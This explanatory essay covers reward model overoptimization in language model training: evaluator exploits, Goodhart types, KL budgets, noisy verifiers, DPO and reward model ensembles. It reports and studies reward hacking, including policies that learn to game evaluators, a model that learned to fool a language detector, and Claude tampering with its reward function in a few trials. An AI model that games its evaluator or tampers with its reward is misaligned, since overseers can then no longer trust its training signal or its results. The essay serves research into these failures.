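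A policy that learns only from its own outputs can still move far from its original behavior. Gao and colleagues contrast best-of-n, which always searches close to the starting policy, with reinforcement learning, in which each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A summarizer that never writes 300-word summaries at the start of training can still reach that length by first moving to 90 words and then 150, provided the score rises along the way. The policy may never find an exploit that has no such path, even if the evaluator would give it the highest possible score.

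### Does the policy have to want a high score?

So far, "exploit" has described what training does to a policy. But people often picture an AI system that is trying to fool its evaluator. The AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) thinks much of the concern about evaluators depends on that picture.

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a "grader", his word for an evaluator, that is secure against an agent as intelligent as the one it grades. He concluded that developers should avoid building agents that aim for high grades, because such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

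Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he gains by deceiving her, so her judgement must hold up against every plan he can think of. She can be a fallible judge if he cares about the work itself, because he then has no reason to deceive her. In a companion essay, Turner argues that a thoughtful agent would even avoid situations likely to fool it about its own values. For example, someone who wants diamonds doesn't want to be tricked into thinking he has them. Turner's answer to building a robust grader is therefore "to not need a robust grader".

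Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards need not produce a model that cares about being judged well. The paper concerns policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning described here for language models. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The update strengthens whatever processes led the robot to do that, such as recognizing trash and picking it up, but the robot need not start to care about the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes without making that their goal.

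### The update exploits the evaluator anyway

FAR.AI's essay responds to this objection by arguing that when a helper supplies the training signal, the optimization process will "try" to exploit the helper even if the main system does not. The quotation marks are FAR.AI's. The process needs no intention to do this, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a summarizer writes either a padded summary or a concise one. It pads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a parameter that training adjusts. If the reward model scores padded summaries higher by Δ, increasing θ raises the expected score at the rate

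Δ × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. The rate stays positive as long as the summarizer sometimes pads and sometimes doesn't, so every update makes padding more common. If each update adds the current rate to θ, the share of padded summaries rises from 10% to 90% in about 53 updates. The calculation doesn't include the gold reward or any goal of the summarizer's, so padding spreads just as quickly if it makes the summaries worse.

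Turner would probably accept this. He says his warning about graders concerns what a trained agent is motivated to do, not grading during training. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it, as padding does in the example. Turner's claim about the agent and FAR.AI's claim about the update can therefore both be true. The resemblance to Go requires only FAR.AI's claim, since the Go adversary didn't need to know what KataGo was either.

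Turner's argument lowers the standard an evaluator has to meet. If the policy isn't searching for the evaluator's errors, the evaluator only needs to be accurate on the outputs the policy writes during training, which are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. But errors on those outputs still matter, because the scores help determine what the policy comes to value. For example, Turner suggests training an agent to want diamonds by rewarding it when it collects them. If the trainers often mistake glass for diamonds, the agent may come to want shiny stones in general.

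Whether the policy aims at a high score also affects what happens when developers fix an error in the evaluator. If a summarizer pads out of habit, further training with a new evaluator that penalizes padding can break the habit. But a summarizer that aims at a high score could use everything it has learned to look for the new evaluator's mistakes, which would be closer to the Go adversary's search.

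### Evidence of intention

The experiments of Gao and colleagues say little about policies of that kind. They discuss their results in terms of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) had divided the ways this happens into four types:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, optimization partly selects for noise in the measure.
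- In *extremal* Goodhart, it leads to unfamiliar cases where the measure no longer tracks quality.
- In *causal* Goodhart, it increases something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure.

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their results because they considered their models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They think extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the fall in gold reward. Their experiments therefore give good reason to think that optimization can exploit an evaluator without a scheming policy, but they provide no evidence about what a scheming policy would do.

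The ring in Go also looks like an extremal failure, if KataGo's developer is right that self-play rarely produces such loops. In both cases, optimization reached situations that the target's training had covered poorly. The Go attackers used a search designed to find such situations, while Gao and colleagues used only ordinary training and best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues warn that adversarial manipulation might abruptly break the trends they measured. Their policies were GPT-3 series models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Today's models are far more capable, so we can no longer safely assume that a policy is too weak for such manipulation.

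In a later essay that discusses models from 2025, Turner withdraws one of his original arguments that models won't seek reward. He had reasoned that a system early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

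Turner thinks nearly all "reward hacking" so far consists of models finding unintended solutions to their tasks, without valuing reward for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards tampering with its reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model could leave its reward function alone and still deliberately look for outputs that its evaluator overrates. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to test for this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" while reasoning may just mean that it wants to do the task well.

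## Which evaluator errors can an optimizer reach?

Most of an evaluator's errors never affect training, because they are on outputs the policy never writes. An *exploit region* is a set of outputs that the evaluator scores highly although their gold reward is low. Its *size* is the probability that the starting policy writes an output in it, and its *height* is how far the evaluator overrates those outputs. Its *findability* is how much sampling and training a given policy needs before it regularly writes such outputs.

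Size and height affect findability, but so does the method of optimization. Reinforcement learning may soon reach a region that best-of-n almost never hits.

### A region of one in 100,000

Suppose a summarizer invents a statistic, a quotation and an expert together in one of every 100,000 summaries, and the evaluator scores those summaries far higher than they deserve.

With best-of-n, the chance that at least one of n summaries falls in the region is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the region's size. Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases this chance from about 1% to about 45%, while the KL divergence rises only from 5.9 to 10.0 nats. A modest increase in KL divergence can therefore correspond to a far more thorough search. Experiments have covered this range of n. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to runs with up to 1,000 outputs and then checked its predictions with 60,000.

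The system keeps the invented summary only if it outscores all the others. Suppose it scores 4 points above average, and the other scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It would beat 999 other summaries about 97% of the time, but 59,999 others only about 15% of the time. A larger sample is more likely to contain the invented summary, but also more likely to contain one that outscores it.

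Reinforcement learning uses smaller batches but carries what it learns from one batch to the next. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on 256 outputs per step. At that rate, the summarizer would take about 390 steps on average to write its first summary in the region. If each such summary doubled the region's probability, the next would take about 195 steps and the one after that about 98. Summaries in the region would be common after roughly 780 steps, half of them needed to produce the first one.

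The wait largely disappears if the evaluator also overrates intermediate outputs. Suppose the three inventions occur independently, each in about one summary in 46. From the first step, an average batch then contains five or six summaries with an invented statistic, and as many with each of the other two inventions. If the evaluator overrates each invention separately, training can make all three more common at the same time, and the full combination follows. If it overrates only the full combination, the wait is still 390 steps. Two regions of equal size and height can therefore differ greatly in how easily training finds them.

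### What a KL budget limits

Developers can also set a *KL budget*, an upper limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Moving a share α of all outputs into a region of size p costs at least

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)) nats.

For half of all summaries and a region of one in 100,000, that is about 5.1 nats. The policy could instead use the same 5.1 nats to favor ordinary summaries that score well. If their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by g points takes g²/2 nats. The table compares the two options. Its last column shows how many points above average the region's summaries must score for both options to raise the average score equally.

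| Share of outputs in the region | Minimum KL cost | Gain from ordinary summaries at that cost | Break-even score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 nats | 0.34 points | 34 |
| 10% | 0.83 nats | 1.3 points | 13 |
| 50% | 5.1 nats | 3.2 points | 6.4 |
| 100% | 11.5 nats | 4.8 points | 4.8 |

A KL budget limits how heavily the policy can concentrate on a rare region. The exploit is a good use of a small budget only if the evaluator overrates it enormously, whereas with a large budget it needs to score only a little higher than the best ordinary summaries.

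However, an update can still make summaries with inventions more likely, because the evaluator gives them the same high score whatever the budget. And 0.06 nats is enough to make the exploit a thousand times more common. In a million summaries, the number containing all three inventions would rise from about 10 to 10,000.

Some errors are so rare that the budget rules them out in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an optimization method to find token sequences that a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that wrote this sequence just 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points. Ordinary selection would raise the reward far more at the same distance.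 No realistic amount of sampling would produce the sequence either.

### Errors that leave selection useful

Independent noise, the cause of regressional Goodhart, inflates the scores of selected outputs, but selecting by score still favors better ones. Suppose true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is their sum. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2, because quality and error have the same distribution.

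More generally, the expected quality is the score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error's variance were 3, an output that scored 4 would have an expected quality of 1. When quality and error have equal variances, the top-scoring output of 1,000 scores about 4.6 on average and has an expected quality of 2.3. The top-scoring output of 60,000 scores about 6.0 on average and has an expected quality of about 3.0.

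Further gains in gold reward require increasing amounts of KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, for independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K) in expected gold reward. For σ = 1, the limit is 3.4 points at 5.9 nats and 4.5 points at 10 nats.

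The amount of preference data separately limits the maximum gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fM)), where M is the number of comparisons and f is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and f = 1/1,000, the limit is about 3.3 points. Raising the KL budget above 5.3 nats then cannot increase the maximum gain, because the comparisons contain too little information about which outputs are best. Doubling the limit would take about 800 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow only logarithmically with the amount of data, since a larger budget risks overoptimization.

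### Errors that defeat selection

Noise is much more harmful when its size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example that fits an evaluator who scores very good and very bad summaries exactly but average ones erratically. Quality again follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The evaluator adds a normally distributed error with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The average error is zero at every level of quality.

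The expected quality of an output is then about 0.9 if it scores 2, but about 0.3 if it scores 4. Excellent summaries are so rare that nearly every score of 4 belongs to an average summary with a large error. At still higher scores, expected quality rises a little but stays below 1. So gold reward can fall as the score rises, even though the evaluator is unbiased and its errors are all of ordinary size.

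In extremal Goodhart, the evaluator's error depends on how unfamiliar the output is. Selection may then favour summaries with three invented details because the evaluator overrates them, even if their quality is below average.

If some errors are very large, selecting for high scores can fail to select for quality, even when the errors are unrelated to quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t points is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. One output in 100,000 then has an error above 46 points, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A region with errors that large would exceed the break-even score of 34 in the table, so the policy would gain from exploiting it in just 1% of its outputs.

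Exploiting even larger errors takes less KL divergence for the same gain in average score. Raising the chance of an error above 100 points from one in a million to one in a hundred adds more than 1 point to the average and takes 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 points from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives the same gain with 0.013 nats. With normally distributed scores, a gain of 1 point takes 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any chosen average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly improve it, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

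They also prove a version for selection, where the system accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. It makes three assumptions:

- Error and quality are independent.
- The error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above.
- Quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the accepted outputs returns to the average before selection. It does not fall below that average, because the error is independent of quality. If error and quality are also independent but both have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases expected quality without limit.

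These results show what is possible and what happens in the limit, but not that training would find a catastrophic policy. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling and a smaller one. On 16,000 outputs written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. This is some evidence that the errors are light-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 would miss a region containing one in 100,000 outputs about 85% of the time.

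Gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which should not have happened if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent in practice. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test an evaluator on held-out outputs before they train against it. This reveals little about its errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. The invented summaries make up 1 in 100,000 of that policy's outputs, so if the evaluator overrates them by 10 points, they add only 0.0001 points to its average error. Gao and colleagues held out 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 outputs, to test their reward models. A test of that size would have only an 18% chance of including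 at least one invented summary.

Low average error alone does not guarantee low *regret*, the difference between a policy's gold reward and that of the best available policy. Regret can still be large after optimization. If nothing limits how far the summarizer moves and no other output scores higher, the policy with the highest proxy reward writes only invented summaries. Making the region ten times smaller cuts its contribution to the average error tenfold but leaves that policy's regret unchanged.

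More formal work supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an earlier theoretical result that a few situations with corrupted rewards can cause nearly the worst possible regret. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2023) showing that a policy can fail when trained on a reward model fitted in the standard way. A policy trained on a *pessimistic* reward model, which gives lower scores where it has little data, succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. Pessimism helps because unfamiliar outputs no longer score highly by default. But it also lowers the scores of good outputs that are rare in the data, so the comparison data must cover the kinds of outputs that a good policy would write.

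These results describe the worst case or the best possible optimizer. A real training run may stop before it reaches the region, or may never find it.

### Random and systematic errors

Many experiments on this question use evaluators that simply accept or reject an answer. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The difference between them is

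J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

With both rates at 20%, correct answers keep 60% of their normal advantage, so training should be slower but still move in the right direction. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that they inverted every test result for the whole group of programs. They then tested the trained models on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

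Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 late in training when the results used to train it were all correct. Inverting the results for 5–20% of groups lowered this score by less than 1 percentage point on average, though at 20% the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting 30% lowered the score by 2 points, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially.

Inverting every result in a group exactly reverses the weights in its update. Most groups still have correct results, so on average the updates go in the right direction. Errors in the results of individual programs can instead scramble the ranking within a group. The model's best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of individual programs, and 0.891 when they inverted every result in 10% of groups.

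Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Because Plesner and colleagues drew their errors at random, the policy had no pattern to learn. Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on a property of the question or answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning, even when the evaluator rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other to fool the language detector.

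Systematic false positives did more damage. In one experiment, the evaluator accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", and the policy learned to open with that word. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared to 85.6% with a correct evaluator. When the accepted word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

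Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how well a pattern correlates with correct answers. For each pattern, they averaged the weights a correct evaluator would have given outputs containing it. Frequent patterns with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a positive average could spread along with the correct answers they accompanied.

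Rare patterns with a negative average became rarer and had no effect on training. The estimate of 390 steps for the invented summaries assumes that their probability stays constant until the policy first produces one. If the evaluator gives low scores to most similar summaries, training may make the invented ones rarer before that happens.

An evaluator with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate policy. In another experiment, the evaluator accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and the policy's accuracy plateaued. When the evaluator accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

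Systematic errors are less dangerous when the policy cannot learn a general behavior that exploits them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models with wrong reference answers that a language model had generated. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. That loss is larger than the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper might suggest, but much smaller than the collapse caused by "python".

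AI judges can make random and systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in the number and pattern of their errors.

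## What happens to true quality as optimization against a reward model increases?

The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Earlier work on reward models had reported the same pattern anecdotally, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. They wanted to predict how far developers could optimize against a reward model before the gold reward began to fall.

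### The rise and fall of gold reward

The starting policy, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small.

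As optimization increased, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. One formula fitted the gold reward for each method. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the gain in gold reward over that policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how soon further optimization starts to lower it. The proxy reward instead grows roughly in proportion to d.

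The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold reward is a²/(4b). At twice that value of d, or four times the KL divergence, the gain has disappeared. The table shows an example with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1.2 | 0.83 |
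| 150 | 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

In this example, drawing about 150 times the optimal number of outputs loses only a quarter of the gain. Best-of-n overoptimizes slowly because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is bd. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, again invented values, the peak is 0.9 points at 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.16 moves the peak to 1.3 points at 70 nats, so the peak is very sensitive to b. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite, but Gao and colleagues tried alternatives and found that they fitted or extrapolated less well.

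In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, but used far more KL divergence both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. The coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with reward model size, so each doubling brought a similar change. For reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient a fit every size, and only b changed. Larger policies, however, overoptimized about as much as smaller ones.

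More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting which response the gold model preferred. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693, and 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeated training on the same data did not make up for the shortage. Four passes over those 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

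Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, developers could estimate a reward model's robustness before training a policy against it.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward than policies trained without one, but no measurable extra gold reward. The penalty's effect resembled early stopping because it only made the policy stop moving sooner. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slowed the policy's movement, and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues did not know why.

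A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful if it stops the policy near the peak in gold reward. But the proxy reward doesn't show where that peak is, so developers need some measure of gold reward to choose the penalty's weight.

### A scaling law for preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues combined their limits from the KL budget and the amount of data into a rule for the best achievable gold reward. It grows roughly with

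√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold standard. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used the gold model's scores to pick the preferred response in each of 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

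For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(ln M) and ln M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in this peak, while curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) had a small but statistically significant advantage over ln M when the labels contained no noise. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, √(ln M) explained 94.7–96.3% of the variation. The evidence that gold reward grows very slowly with data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for √(ln M) specifically.

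On a curve of this shape, about half the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000. The curve fits closely enough that a flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons, like the one Gao and colleagues saw, is unlikely. The 2,000-comparison threshold may depend on the language model used to build the reward model.

The law predicts the height of the peak, but not how quickly gold reward falls after it. The peaks in the experiment were also found by using the gold model to choose n, which a developer could not do without a similar measure. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so the law remains untested for the kind of training that moves a policy furthest from its starting point.

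### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment* methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train a policy on human comparisons without first building a reward model. They rearrange Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to get an implied score for any output. This score is the penalty's weight times the logarithm of the output's new probability divided by its old one. Training adjusts the policy until the implied scores agree with the comparisons.

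In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty weights. As a stand-in for gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three methods. With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately. One method, IPO, showed little or no overoptimization at the largest size.

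Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. These fits therefore show that the rise and fall is common, but they don't establish either formula as a general law.

The decline needs a different explanation here, because no separate reward model scores the policy's new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most possible outputs largely unconstrained. Suppose the data compare the same two responses twice, with each preferred once, and the starting policy is equally likely to produce either. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever the trained policy keeps the two equally likely, even if it almost always produces a third response that is absent from the data.

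Gold reward can fall even when the policy tries out no outputs during training, so a fall is weak evidence that the policy found its evaluator's errors by trial and error, as the Go adversary did. Correcting for length, a known bias, changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but the corrected models still overoptimized.

### Smooth averages and sudden exploits

These curves average over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

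| Outputs drawn | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The best-of-n formula predicts that the gold reward will rise once and then fall, but here it falls and then recovers. The best answer appears among the first ten outputs, and further optimization replaces it with a worse one.

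A smooth decline in average gold reward can also come from a single severe exploit. Suppose that on every prompt the policy writes a certain exploit once in 10,000 outputs, that the exploit is always selected when it appears, and that it lowers gold reward by 3 points. Best-of-100 selects it on 1% of prompts, best-of-1,000 on 9.5% and best-of-10,000 on 63%, so the average loss grows from 0.03 points to 0.29 and then 1.9. The average declines gradually even though each prompt loses either 3 points or none. The curve alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is one severe exploit or many small errors that slowly accumulate.

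Under reinforcement learning, the same exploit could make true quality collapse suddenly, because a policy that finds it on one prompt may start using it on all of them. The Go attack on the patched KataGo also succeeded abruptly, and a curve fitted to the earlier part of that run would have predicted continued failure. The formulas for reward models describe a gradual decline in average quality, so a developer who relied on them could miss an exploit that the policy hasn't yet found.

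### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an output that exploits a mistake in one may not work on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with *ensembles* of five reward models. All five were trained on the same comparisons, but with different random starting values in their final layer and with the data in a different order.

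They combined the five scores in three ways. The simplest was the mean. Worst-case scoring used the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Suppose four models give a padded summary 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a concise summary 1.5. The padded summary then ranks higher by the mean, 2 to 1.5, but lower under worst-case scoring, 1 to 1.5.

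| Method | Padded summary | Concise summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the padded summary because one large error outweighs four sound scores. The two conservative methods favour the concise one.

Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 outputs, neither conservative method led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it.

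With PPO, the conservative ensemble methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. When the labels were noisy, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and its policy performed significantly worse as a result. A weak penalty may therefore be enough if the ensemble has already removed the errors that are easiest to exploit.

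Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they were trained on. From each, they trained five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Similar held-out accuracy therefore did not ensure that optimizing against different reward models would favor the same outputs.

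Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs, and ensembles worked better when each member had its own pretraining run. In one best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, the summary selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one from five different runs raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores usually did about as well as more conservative ways of combining them, in contrast to the results of Coste and colleagues.

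Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* describes several attempts, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three output layers led to gold rewards similar to those from three separate models. However, the gold model came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so it might have missed errors it shared with them.

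### Errors that every evaluator shares

The benefit of adding members depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If m reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula to analyse best-of-n, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of a combined evaluator.

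Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that raised scores from every reward model in their ensembles, so even penalizing disagreement among the models would not have prevented them. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain a mistake.

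Evaluators from different developers may not be varied enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four language models from different families, including the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Because the reward was an average, it is unclear whether all four models made the same mistake or a large error by one outweighed the others.

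The gold model can share these errors. Suppose a proxy overrates padded summaries by 2 points and the gold model overrates them by 1.5. The measured gap is then only half a point, and the gold reward may keep rising after the summaries have become worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might make their synthetic results a poor guide to real training. In their riddle example, the gold model scored the answer "pothole" higher than the usual answer, "sponge".

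Eisenstein and colleagues could see the effect of a shared error because they measured quality in two ways. They used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and they prompted PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, to compare outputs. Policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization when judged by PaLM 2 than when scored by the larger reward model. A gold model trained on the same data as the proxy can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

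Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores from an ensemble of reward models are not enough to distinguish a shared error from real quality. If five reward models all give padded summaries 2 extra points, their scores are the same whether or not padding deserves those points. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure from outside the ensemble.

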